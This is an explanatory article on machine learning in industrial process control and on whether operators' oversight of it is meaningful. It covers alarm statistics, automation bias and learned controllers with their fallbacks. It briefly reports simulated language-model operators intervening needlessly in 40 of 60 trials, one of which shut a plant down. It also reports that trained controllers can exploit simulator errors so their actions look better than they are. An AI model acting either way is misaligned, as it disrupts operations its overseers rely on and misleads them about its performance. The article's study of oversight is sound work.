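# Machine learning in industrial process control and how far human oversight of it works

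## How plants are controlled, where machine learning enters, and what oversight means

Industrial process control is the automatic regulation of temperatures, pressures, flows and levels in plants that run day and night, such as refineries, chemical works, pipelines and power systems. Simple devices handle most of this regulation. An operator monitors them from a control-room console and steps in when they no longer hold the plant steady. Companies have begun to add machine learning, software whose behaviour comes from training on data, to choose operating settings and flag abnormal behaviour. They usually name the operator as the safeguard against its mistakes. This safeguard works only if operators can tell good outputs from bad ones and act accordingly, and researchers can measure whether they do.

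### One pressure, layer by layer

Gas pressure in a closed vessel is a convenient example. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) gives figures for one such vessel, a reactor in a simulated chemical plant that turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen. The reactor normally runs at 3.0 bar. The pressure rises when hydrogen forms faster than it escapes, and a valve on the vent line lets the hydrogen out.

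A sensor measures the pressure and passes the reading to a basic controller. Once a minute the controller subtracts the reading from its setpoint, the value it has to hold, and moves the vent valve by a short rule:

valve position = b + K × error + I

Here b is the valve's normal position, K is a fixed gain, and I is a scaled running sum of past errors, which keeps correcting the valve until no steady offset remains. K is negative in this loop, so a reading above the setpoint opens the vent. The controller ignores errors of up to 0.015 bar so that measurement noise doesn't move the valve. The pressure takes about 33 minutes to settle after a setpoint change.

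A large plant can have thousands of these loops. A distributed control system links their controllers over a network and brings the readings, setpoints and alarms to the operator's screens. In the simulated plant, the operator can move the pressure setpoint anywhere between 2.5 and 3.4 bar from the console. The pressure may still reach an unsafe level on the way to a setpoint in that range.

Each basic controller regulates one variable, but a change in heating or feed disturbs several at once, so many plants add model predictive control on top. As Xiao and Wu explain in *AI4X Roadmap* (2025), it calculates a sequence of best moves from a forecast of how the process will respond, carries out only the first, then calculates again from fresh measurements at the next step. It also accounts for limits, which Washington University in St. Louis' *ChE 477 Lecture Notes* divide into hard limits, such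 as a cooling-water valve that is already wide open, and soft limits, such as the maximum pressure in a tank, which the process may occasionally exceed a little. The simulated reactor has no such layer, but in a plant that did, it would keep sending the pressure controller new setpoints.

If the pressure keeps rising, an alarm sounds. It clears only once the pressure has fallen some way below the alarm threshold, so that it does not flicker on and off near the limit. Neither the alarm nor the click that acknowledges it changes anything in the plant, so the operator has to work out the cause and choose a response. *Control systems*, a guidance page for major-hazard sites from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to act correctly about one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions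 and training, a company may claim one in a hundred at best. These figures are planning assumptions for safety calculations and do not measure how a particular control room performs.

The safety instrumented system backs up the operator. HSE describes it as sensors, logic and final elements, such as valves, that detect a dangerous condition and bring the plant to a safe state. It acts at two pressure thresholds, which nobody at the console can change. At 4.00 bar it stops the reactor's heating and fully opens the vent and a second discharge valve. At 4.35 bar it also cuts the feed to 40 per cent and stops the plant.

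One fault that Vyas and Mercangöz simulate, a pressure sensor that reads 1.2 bar too low, shows the value of keeping this last layer separate. When the true pressure is 3.0 bar, the sensor reads 1.8, so the controller closes the vent and the pressure rises. When the true pressure reaches 4.00 bar, the screen shows 2.8, which is still below the setpoint, and a high-pressure alarm that relies on the same sensor does not sound, so an operator who trusted the screen would have no reason to act. The safety system trips anyway because it does not use that sensor's reading.

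In the simulation, the safety system always works from the true pressure, but real instruments are less dependable. University of Michigan's *Safety Module 2* (2021) describes the 2005 accident at the Buncefield oil depot in England. A tank's level gauge failed, so its alarms did not go off, and the independent high-level switch failed as well. The tank overflowed and the depot exploded. All of that equipment was conventional, but a learned system that takes its data from a stuck gauge has the same problem.

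Some layers of protection need neither software nor an operator. Ordinary storage tanks may tolerate one pound per square inch of pressure or less, and a warm afternoon or a delivery of liquid is enough to raise the pressure. *Hazardous storage tank pressure protection and emissions control*, a trade article by Cruz, a manager at the valve maker Emerson, describes the mechanical devices that then act in turn: a regulator that sends vapour to a recovery system or flare, a vent to the open air, and a much larger emergency vent in case of a nearby fire.

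### Where machine learning sits

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all, mapped the uses of AI onto these layers in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The document places predictive models mostly in the layers from field devices up to site-wide supervision, and language models mostly in the business networks above, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

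The least visible use of machine learning is estimating quantities that no instrument measures. A "soft sensor" could use the reactor's temperature, pressure and vent flow to estimate how much isopropanol has reacted, which otherwise requires an analyser or a laboratory sample. The review *Generative Model Predictive Control in Manufacturing Processes* (2025) points out that such estimates capture associations between inputs and outputs, not the mechanism that links them, so it is hard to trace a prediction back to the process. An operator who doubts an estimate also has no gauge to check it against.

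Learned models also help choose setpoints, either by supplying the forecast in model predictive control or by replacing the optimiser. Anomaly detectors compare current readings with a learned model of normal operation. With the biased pressure sensor, a detector might flag that the low pressure reading is inconsistent with a nearly closed vent and steady hydrogen production. Pipeline leak detection is also a form of anomaly detection.

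Machine learning is also used to rank alarms. One broken pump can set off several alarms, and HSE's guidance already describes fixed rules for reducing their number, such as suppressing the "high" alarm once the "high-high" alarm is active. A learned ranking replaces the fixed rule with an estimate of each alarm's importance. Its errors are hard for an operator to catch because the alarm that matters may be far down the list.

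Since about 2024, developers have also tried language models as assistants that answer operators' questions. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes one that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to recommend changes in steps of 5 per cent with 30-second pauses and to flag impossible readings such as negative flows. In November 2025 Honeywell (2025), a maker of control systems, announced a pilot of an AI assistant for operators at TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Honeywell and TotalEnergies pilot AI-assisted control room*, the assistant runs on top of the distributed control system and shows operators predictions alongside operating data. Both accounts of the pilot come from Honeywell's announcement, so they show that the product is in a control room but give little evidence of how well operators use it.

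CISA and its partners say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants. Researchers are testing how much the models could do short of making those decisions. In the simulated acetone plant, 18 of 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop when nobody intervened. In other runs, language models acted as the operator, starting standby pumps and changing setpoints. A separate check screened each action, and the models could not override the safety system. Three of the four models cut the number of stops to between 5 and 8.

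### Advisory mode and closed loop

Oversight depends more on whether the operator or the system carries out a change than on which algorithm proposed it. In advisory mode, the system recommends a change, such as a pressure setpoint of 3.2 bar, and the operator decides whether to enter it. In closed loop, the system writes the setpoint to the controller itself, while the operator supervises and can override it.

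An operator who does nothing therefore blocks the change in the first arrangement and lets it through in the second. Records of an advisory system show each time someone accepts or declines its advice, while records of a closed-loop system show human involvement only when someone overrides it. We would expect a month without overrides whether an attentive operator was supervising a good system or the operator never looked.

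Plants have moved from one mode to the other before, with advanced process control, the family that includes model predictive control. *Earning The Right To Close The Loop in Industrial AI*, by itotinsider, traces that history. In the 1970s engineers only read the results of advanced process control off mainframes. From the mid-1980s it made live recommendations, most of which operators at first overrode. In the 1990s companies let it change settings within narrow bounds, and since the 2000s it has run around the clock on thousands of units, though operators can still override it. The article places most industrial AI at the read-only stage, with the first systems now giving advice. TwinThread, an AI vendor, sponsored the article but would have gained more from a bolder claim. Alhazmi (2026), in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*,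 likewise finds that language models have entered process engineering mostly outside the closed loop.

An advisory system can offer several options instead of a single proposal. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, a tool in a power-grid control room that gives operators evidence for and against a range of options. Its designers hope that this draws on operators' expertise and reduces both blind acceptance and blind refusal. It also makes operators' decisions harder to record, because "accepted" and "rejected" no longer adequately describe what they did.

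### Nominal and meaningful oversight

Oversight is nominal when a person is formally responsible for checking a system but is no more likely to reject its wrong outputs than its right ones. It is meaningful when the person has the information, time, skill and authority to intervene, and is more likely to reject wrong outputs than right ones.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, break the first half of that definition into questions that apply to any control room. Does the operator have the relevant information, notice it and read it correctly? Can the operator act, and would any intervention work in the time left? They warn that giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm creates an illusion of control. The operator with the biased pressure sensor fails at the first question, even if the job description includes oversight.

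Good conditions still do not guarantee good checking. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) finds mixed results across the research and notes the irony that organisations adopt these systems hoping to outperform human experts, then ask the same experts to catch the errors. The second half of the definition therefore needs its own test, which must measure both the share of wrong outputs that the operator rejects and the share of right outputs that the operator rejects.

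Suppose a system in advisory mode makes 200 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Operator (illustrative) | Rejects wrong advice | Rejects right advice | Gap | d′ | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber-stamping | 1 of 20 (5%) | 9 of 180 (5%) | 0 points | 0 | 172 of 200 (86%) |
| Reflexive distrust | 18 of 20 (90%) | 162 of 180 (90%) | 0 points | 0 | 36 of 200 (18%) |
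| Judgment | 16 of 20 (80%) | 18 of 180 (10%) | 70 points | 2.1 | 178 of 200 (89%) |

The distrustful operator catches more errors than anyone else but exercises no judgment, because rejecting nine in ten recommendations at random would catch just as many. An operator can also reject correct advice more often than wrong advice, by rejecting correct advice that looks unusual and accepting mistakes that look familiar.

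The column headed d′ comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out the formulas for people who check AI-assisted work. With H for the share of wrong outputs rejected, F for the share of right outputs rejected, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse of the normal distribution function,

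d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)  and  c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

The first measures how well a person tells correct items from incorrect ones, and the second, c, measures how reluctant that person is to reject anything. For the three operators, c is about 1.6, −1.3 and 0.2. The paper warns that a test "rewards suspicion" if it counts only the errors caught.

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute. The rubber-stamper reaches 86 per cent only because the system is usually right, and if only 2 of the 200 recommendations were wrong, the same habits would give the rubber-stamper a higher score than the operator who exercises judgment. In the table, that operator stops 15 more bad moves than the rubber-stamper but also rejects 9 more good ones. With only 2 bad moves in 200, the operator would stop 1.5 more on average and reject about 10 more good ones, so judgment would be worthwhile only if a bad move did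 at least six or seven times as much harm as losing a good one. That is often a safe assumption in a refinery, but it depends on how much damage a bad move would do.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets from outside process control, including skin-cancer diagnosis and the detection of faked videos, with more than 41,000 human judgments. When people had first disagreed with the AI, they rejected its advice 80 per cent of the time when it was wrong and 66 per cent of the time when it was right. This 14-point gap suggests stubbornness more than judgment. However, these rates cover only cases where people first disagreed with the AI. The AI was right 77 per cent of the time, and people made many of the same errors it did, so they never questioned them. If everyone who first agreed with the AI kept that answer, people rejected about 45 per cent of wrong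 advice and 18 per cent of right advice across all cases. Any such pair of rates therefore needs a statement of which outputs it covers.

The same test works on software that supervises a plant. Alhazmi put language models in charge of the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used as a benchmark for decades, and the models kept it running in 153 of 156 trials. In 60 of the trials the right course was to leave the plant alone, but the models intervened in 40 of those, and one intervention shut the plant down. Conventional advanced control kept the plant running through all the same disturbances and never intervened needlessly.

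The test is hard to apply in a control room for three reasons. First, someone has to decide which outputs were wrong, preferably by a standard fixed in advance. Advice that the operator rejected was never carried out, so its result is unknown unless a simulator can replay the situation with and without it. Second, wrong outputs are rare, so the measured catch rate is imprecise. If an operator catches 16 out of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58 to 92 per cent. Third, an operator may reject a bad output for a bad reason. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an experiment with language models as overseers, therefore checks whether each rejection names the rule that the output broke.

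An anomaly detector's worst failure is missing a real fault, so the test also has to treat "no alarm" as an output. An operator who investigates falling pressure when the leak detector has not gone off has rejected that output, while one who waits for the alarm has accepted it. If there is a leak, psychologists call waiting an omission error, as distinct from a commission error, which is acting on wrong advice.

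### What each kind of evidence can show about the gap

Theory, mostly from psychology, predicts whether the two rates should rise or fall as a system becomes more reliable or an operator busier, but not how large they are in a given plant. Reports from running plants at best show how often operators overrode a system, and that figure combines overrides of right and wrong outputs. The operator in the table who exercises judgment overrides 17 per cent of all recommendations, about the same share as someone who rejects one in six at random.

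Tests of detectors don't include the operator. They measure how many false alarms arrive for each real one, and so how hard the operator's task is. Accident investigations reconstruct minute by minute what one operator saw and did. They can show why a check failed, but they don't establish how often checks fail, because investigators rarely write up the times when the same operator caught the problem. Most of the accidents on record also involve conventional alarms or leak detection. The operator's situation, with an uncertain signal and little time, carries over to machine learning more than the behaviour of the software does.

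Rules establish what authority an operator has on paper, and surveys record what operators believe they do. Logs give more direct evidence of what operators actually do. For example, someone who acknowledges an alarm two seconds after it sounds hardly had time to think about it. Only controlled experiments routinely yield both rates, because the experimenter inserts the errors and knows where they are. To get enough errors in an afternoon, experimenters usually make the system wrong far more often than a company would tolerate in a plant, so participants have more reason to check it than working operators do.

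## Why people stop checking systems that are usually right

An operator in a running plant may go months without seeing the system make a mistake. Psychological theory predicts that operators will check less under those conditions, and part of that decline seems reasonable because most checks find nothing when errors are rare.

### What automation leaves to the operator

The classic account, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), comes from process control. It describes a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators still do the tasks the designer could not automate, often handling start-ups and faults, but they lose the routine work that taught them how the plant behaves.

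Operators' manual skill fades first. Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while novices make it swing around the target. Timing and a sense of how strongly the plant responds deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may control the plant like a novice again. The operator's corrections can then cause swings that are hard to tell apart from those caused by a fault.

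Knowledge of the process also depends on use, and classroom teaching is a poor replacement. In 1983 many automated plants still had operators who had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that later generations, who now run the control rooms, would lack their skills. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process.

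Bainbridge cites laboratory work showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Alarms can monitor the process instead, but someone still has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. If the vent on the simulated acetone reactor slowly blocked, the pressure would stay at 3.0 bar while the controller opened the valve further and further.

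The hardest problem Bainbridge raises is how an operator can check a computer that makes decisions faster than a person and from more variables. The operator cannot check the decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if the company automated them because human judgement was inadequate, it has little reason to rely on that judgement to check them. Bainbridge calls the operator's job "an impossible task", which is a little too strong, since an operator can often see that a setpoint breaks a known limit without retracing the calculation. A setpoint that is within limits but wrong for the current feed is much harder to catch.

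The paper is a short argument based on other people's studies and offers no new measurements. Still, it concludes that the systems that need intervention least often may need the most spending on operator training, which is awkward for companies.

### How each success reduces checking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, attribute both complacency and automation bias to how people divide limited attention. They describe complacency as monitoring a system too little to notice its failures, and automation bias as relying on its output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of searching for information oneself. Operators with several jobs look where looking is most likely to matter, so they check a system less when it is nearly always right.

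When an operator skips a check and nothing goes wrong, the next check seems less necessary, so the operator is more likely to skip that one too. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not cure it. Competition for attention cannot be the whole explanation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias even when people had only one task.

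People who accept an output unchecked usually don't learn whether it was right, which makes the habit hard to break. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Biswas (2026) simulated 400 users who could solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it. Only verifying revealed how good the answer was. When users could see colleagues accepting answers unchecked, doing the same became more attractive, and an index of overreliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51. Making colleagues' checks visible reversed the rise. The simulation assumes that people copy each other and doesn't test whether they do. In a control room, a new operator who sees the rest of the shift acknowledge an alarm and carry on might well learn to do the same.

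A visible failure may make people check a system more carefully only for a short time. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing AI agents, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the participants were not plant operators. But a plant may run correctly for months between failures, so any extra checking could lapse long before the next one.

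### One real alarm in 521

Operators also stop responding to alarms that are usually false. If a pipeline has one real leak in ten years, and its detector catches that leak but also gives one false alarm a week, the operators will get about 520 false alarms and one true one over the ten years. Only 1 alarm in 521, or about 0.2 per cent, is real.

The detector may be very good. If it tests the line once a minute, it runs 10,080 tests a week and gets all but one of them right. Before an alarm, the chance that a leak has just begun is about 1 in 5.2 million. An alarm raises that chance about ten thousandfold, and it is still low only because leaks are so rare. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, describe the same problem in cars, where even a sensitive alarm with a low false-alarm rate is mostly wrong when it sounds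 because collisions are rare. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, keeping misses low makes the false alarms worse, and people may then ignore the aid altogether, which is known as the "cry-wolf" effect.

Operators' own experience makes the alarm look even less useful than it is. If four crews share the console equally, each operator gets a false alarm about every four weeks but a real leak only once every 40 years, on average. Nearly half of operators would finish a 30-year career without a real leak on their shift.

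It can still be right to stop the line. If the only choices are to stop or carry on, the operator should stop when

p × L > C

where p is the probability of a leak, L is the loss that stopping now would avoid if the leak is real, and C is the cost of stopping, including any risk from the shutdown and restart. Oil that has already escaped does not count towards L.

Suppose, for illustration, that a stop costs $50,000 and that stopping promptly for a real leak avoids $100 million in damage. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the probability of a leak exceeds 1 in 2,000, and after a single alarm it is 1 in 521. Over ten years the company would pay about $26 million for 521 stops and avoid $100 million in damage. If a prompt stop avoided only $10 million, the threshold would be 1 in 200, and it would be better to keep pumping. The fact that an alarm is nearly always false is therefore not enough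 for an operator to decide whether to stop, because the decision also depends on the cost of a stop and the damage it would avoid.

### When the alarm comes back

Further alarms change the probability by an amount that depends on why they repeat. The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds of a leak after the alarm = odds before × P(alarm | leak) / P(alarm | no leak)

Each P is the probability of an alarm given the condition after the bar. After one alarm, the odds of a leak are 1 to 520. A continuing leak would almost certainly trigger another alarm within ten minutes, so the top of the fraction is about 1. If false alarms came at random, once a week on average, the chance of one in any ten minutes would be about 1 in 1,008. A second alarm within ten minutes would therefore multiply the odds by about 1,008, to about 1.9 to 1, making a leak more likely than not.

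False alarms often share a cause, such as a drifting flow meter or a pump start, so both probabilities in the formula have to take the earlier alarm as given. If the cause of the first false alarm has an 80 per cent chance of triggering a second, the repeat multiplies the odds of a leak by only 1/0.8, or 1.25. Five such repeats would still leave the probability of a leak below 0.6 per cent. Treating them as five independent warnings would greatly overestimate that probability.

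The opposite mistake is to keep accepting the same explanation however many alarms sound. An operator who attributes an alarm to a pump start can work out when the effects of the start should have died away. If they would have gone by now in 95 per cent of cases, an alarm that persists multiplies the odds of a leak by 20. A reading from an instrument that does not share the suspected fault, or a phone call about a smell of oil, can raise the odds much further. Operators had to interpret repeated leak alarms during the 2021 San Pedro Bay pipeline spill off California.

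### Time to find out

Operators usually have a third option, which is to check before deciding. Suppose a check takes t minutes and always settles the question, while a real leak does r dollars of damage a minute. Checking first adds p × r × t to the expected damage, but avoids the cost of an unnecessary stop in the 1 − p of cases with no leak. It is better than stopping at once when

t < (C / r) × odds against a leak

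If the $100 million of damage builds up evenly over 500 minutes, r is $200,000 and C / r is 15 seconds.

| What the operator knows (illustrative) | Probability of a leak | Longest check worth making before stopping |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.19% | 130 minutes |
| A repeat that a shared cause would produce 80% of the time | 0.24% | 104 minutes |
| A repeat after the shared cause should have ended | 3.7% | 6.5 minutes |
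| A repeat independent of the first | 66% | 8 seconds |

A short check is therefore a sensible response to a single alarm. Problems arise when new evidence shortens the time available and the operator keeps diagnosing at the same pace. Manual operators spent a quarter to half an hour getting a feel for the plant, which would fit easily into the time available in the first two rows, but not the third. Real diagnosis may be quicker or slower, and it may not settle the question, in which case the time was wasted.

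Bainbridge draws similar boundaries. A person can handle the shutdown if the process can be left for several minutes while they work out what is happening. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences are unacceptable, the company should not build the process. For failures in between, thoroughly practised responses can give the operator more time. One such response could be to stop the line first and diagnose the fault afterwards.

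### Who takes the blame

A company that wants operators to follow the stopping rule is asking them to make 520 unnecessary stops in ten years, each with a visible cost. Gaube and colleagues list the perceived costs of errors and interventions among the factors that affect how people interpret a warning. After a spill, though, everyone can see which alarm was real, and it is easy to blame the operator who didn't act on it.

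*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person nearest the controls takes the blame for a failure over which they had limited control, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, which involved conventional automation and no machine learning. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off pumps that had started automatically. More than a third of the core melted. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident, but early headlines blamed human error. The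 presidential commission described systemic problems, yet wrote that human failures had turned a minor incident into a major accident.

Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but argues that the operators alone were blamed when other people had designed the displays and put off the maintenance. Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s. Its software caused massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that no dose had been delivered, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the fault, and responsibility had already been assigned after months of inquiry by the time the story broke.

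These are a few famous cases chosen to explain an idea, so they cannot show how often operators are unfairly blamed. They do suggest that when a company names an operator as the safeguard for a learned system but doesn't give them the information or authority to intervene, the operator mainly serves as someone to hold responsible.

### What is wrong with deferring

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two ways an operator can go wrong when evidence against the system is accessible. In weak automation bias, the operator follows the system without looking at that evidence. In strong automation bias, the operator looks at it and follows the system anyway. Suppose a leak detector is silent while less oil leaves a pipeline than enters it. An operator who never compares the inlet and outlet flow meters shows the weak form. One who notices the shortfall but keeps pumping, assuming a real leak would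 have set off the detector, shows the strong form.

They regard the weak form as negligence, provided the evidence was practically accessible. An unreasonable workload or a badly designed display can make it inaccessible. They object to the strong form, deference, on two grounds.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that deferring to a detector can undermine autonomy, since an operator who believes there is a leak but acts as if there were none is not acting on their own judgement. They concede that this does not cover an operator who is unsure and sincerely trusts the detector more, but say that trust should at least respond to evidence. It can survive one error, but if it never changes after repeated errors, the person is no longer really judging. This standard is fair but hard to meet in a plant where operators see few of the system's errors. It also makes the company partly responsible, because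 requiring a written justification for overriding a recommendation but not for accepting it makes deferring easier. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) likewise argues from two US missile defence systems that an organisation's training and rules can make people more likely to rely on the machine or on their own judgement.

They also argue from a duty to judge, an idea they take from debates about autonomous weapons. Someone whose decision could kill people should be able to justify it with reasons about the case at hand. The system usually being right is a reason to trust it in general, but doesn't explain the missing oil. This argument seems persuasive for a decision to keep pumping near homes, but it has much less force for a setpoint change that saves a little steam.

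Deference is also hard to identify from a single decision. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosbach and others in which 28 pathology experts made 560 estimates with AI help. In 67 cases, they replaced their own assessment with the AI's, which improved the result 29 times and made it worse 38 times. An expert who switched could not have known whether doing so would help.

### When relying without checking is rational

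Jovchevski and colleagues write that deferring to a system can be rational when it reliably outperforms people on tasks they cannot verify in a reasonable time. There is also a case for skipping checks that people could make, because operators could spend the time on something more likely to matter.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out where that argument holds, using a model of people who check AI-drafted work. Let q be the share of outputs that are wrong, κ the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there, R the minutes needed to repair it and c the minutes it costs if it gets through. The first minute of checking finds an error with a probability of about q/κ and saves c − R minutes when it does. Checking therefore pays only if

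q > κ / (c − R)

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10, and missing it loses 600, so the threshold error rate is about 0.85 per cent. Below that rate, a sensible person stops checking. Above it, in the model, the person checks less as the system improves, so the share of all outputs that go out with an undetected error stays at the threshold. Improving the system therefore saves time but doesn't make the results safer until the error rate falls below the threshold.

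The argument fails if nobody knows the error rate. Lijo calculates that showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below the threshold requires a run of checked outputs with no errors. The number needed is about 3 divided by the threshold, or 352 in the example. Mistakes in a plant can do far more damage than in this example. If a bad setpoint did damage equivalent to 10,000 lost minutes, the threshold would fall to 0.05 per cent. Showing that the error rate was below that would take about 6,000 error-free checks, or ten months at 20 recommendations a day. Retraining the model or changing the feedstock could make those checks out of date. An operator's memory of a good year can't replace them if nobody checked most of the outputs. Overestimating the system's reliability can also lose more time than underestimating it. In Lijo's example, when the error rate is well above the threshold,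 believing the system ten times more reliable than it is loses 33.5 minutes per task, while the opposite error loses 7.

Relying on a system because it is usually right also fails if its errors cluster. Suppose a system is wrong once in 1,000 outputs, but every error falls in the 1 per cent of the time when the plant is behaving abnormally. During those periods, it is wrong once in ten outputs. An operator could reasonably leave it alone on a quiet night but should check it closely during a start-up, when other work is also most likely to interfere with checking.

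An operator may have good reason to rely on the system, but doing so can still undermine the company's safety case. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that a person and an AI checking in parallel add safety as long as their errors are largely uncorrelated. If a detector misses 5 per cent of leaks and an operator independently misses 10 per cent, both miss only 0.5 per cent. If the operator looks for leaks only after the detector raises an alarm, together they miss at least the full 5 per cent. A company may accept that rate, but it cannot then count the operator as a second safeguard.

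## Learned controllers and optimisers in running plants

Companies have installed learned controllers in refineries, chemical plants and cooling systems, and mostly report savings in steam, fuel or electricity. Those figures don't measure whether operators catch the controllers' mistakes. The mistakes a controller can make depend on how it chooses its actions. Model predictive control is a good starting point because learned controllers share much of its method.

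### How model predictive control chooses a move

Besides its forecast and its limits, the controller needs an objective, which scores each possible future, and a horizon, which is how far ahead it looks. Suppose, for illustration, that a reactor is 4 °C above its target. According to the model, each extra 1 per cent of opening on the cooling valve lowers the temperature by 0.5 °C after five minutes and by 1 °C after ten. If u is the size of the move in per cent, the controller could look for the u that minimises

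J = (4 − 0.5u)² + (4 − u)² + 0.25u²

The first two terms penalise the forecast distance from the target at five and ten minutes. The third penalises large valve moves, which disturb other parts of the plant. J is smallest at u = 4, which should leave the reactor 2 °C too hot after five minutes and on target after ten. If the valve can move by at most 3 per cent at a time, the controller chooses u = 3. Real controllers work on the same principle but plan several moves for many variables at once.

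The horizon matters because the process responds slowly. A controller that looked only five minutes ahead, with no penalty for moving the valve, would open it by 8 per cent. The reactor would reach its target temperature after five minutes and be 4 °C too cold five minutes later.

The controller uses fresh measurements to correct for modest errors in its model. If deposits in the cooler halve the cooling effect, the 4 per cent move leaves the reactor 3 °C too hot after five minutes instead of 2 °C, and the controller calculates a further move from that reading. If the model is badly wrong, the controller can still make the temperature swing or take it past a limit.

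A controller's model can itself come from machine learning. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a large data centre where the controller learned a simple linear model by making random changes, within safe bounds, to fan speeds and water flow. Only this forecasting model was learned, and a conventional optimiser still chose the control actions.

### Training without experimenting on the plant

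Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts to take well-rewarded actions more often. An untrained controller acts more or less at random. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) points out that training one from scratch on an industrial plant would take a prohibitive amount of data. Developers therefore train it on a simulator first, or start by having it imitate an existing controller. Any mismatch between the simulator and the plant is then a source of error.

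Some developers build the simulator from plant records. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) did this for coal-fired power stations, where 70 to 100 control variables affect combustion. A controller trained this way can learn to exploit simulator errors that make its actions look better than they are. To guard against this, the developers added small random disturbances to the simulator's inputs and discarded simulated experience wherever the predictions varied too much. They also estimated how often similar conditions and actions appeared in the records, and reduced the reward for rare ones, which keeps the controller close to what operators have done before. Four large power stations in China have used the system, and Zhan and colleagues report that it improved their combustion efficiency.

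Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, had no simulator. They worked at DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, a supplier of building controls, and ran the chillers that supply cold water for air conditioning at a university and at a commercial building. Every five minutes their system, BCOOLER, read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. Its reward was energy consumption with a minus sign. Each decision went roughly as follows:

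1. A program generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obeyed 59 fixed limits.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination over the next 15 minutes, and the highest or lowest values of 24 measurements that also had limits.
3. The program discarded a combination if the average prediction for any of those measurements came too close to its limit. For an upper limit L, it required μ + σ ≤ L, where μ is the average of the ten predictions and σ is their spread.
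4. It chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for spread. In 5 per cent of decisions it instead tried a promising but uncertain combination, to collect new data.

The spread of the ten networks' predictions is a rough measure of uncertainty. If the water must stay below 45 °F (about 7 °C) and the networks predict 44.5 °F on average, the combination passes with a spread of 0.3 °F and fails with a spread of 0.8 °F. But the networks learned from the same data, so their predictions can be close together and all be wrong.

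BCOOLER forecasts, scores and chooses again at every step, much like model predictive control. Specialists disagree about which systems count as reinforcement learning and which as predictive control. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes an earlier Google system for cooling data centres as reinforcement learning, while *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts only the two building trials until a primary source shows that the earlier system was not predictive control. The distinction makes little difference to operators, who have to judge new settings every five minutes.

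### Limits and fallbacks

Someone had to flip a switch before BCOOLER's settings took effect, and the building's control system could still alter any setting that failed a safety check. The fixed rules that normally ran the chillers took over again if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or produced no settings. Trane and the developers could also switch BCOOLER off whenever its choices made them uncomfortable, and only a person could switch it back on.

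Google's data centres had similar arrangements. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) lists eight safeguards. One discards actions in which the system has low confidence. Another has the local control system check each instruction from the cloud against its own limits. A third makes the handover to conventional rules gradual, so that equipment settings do not change suddenly.

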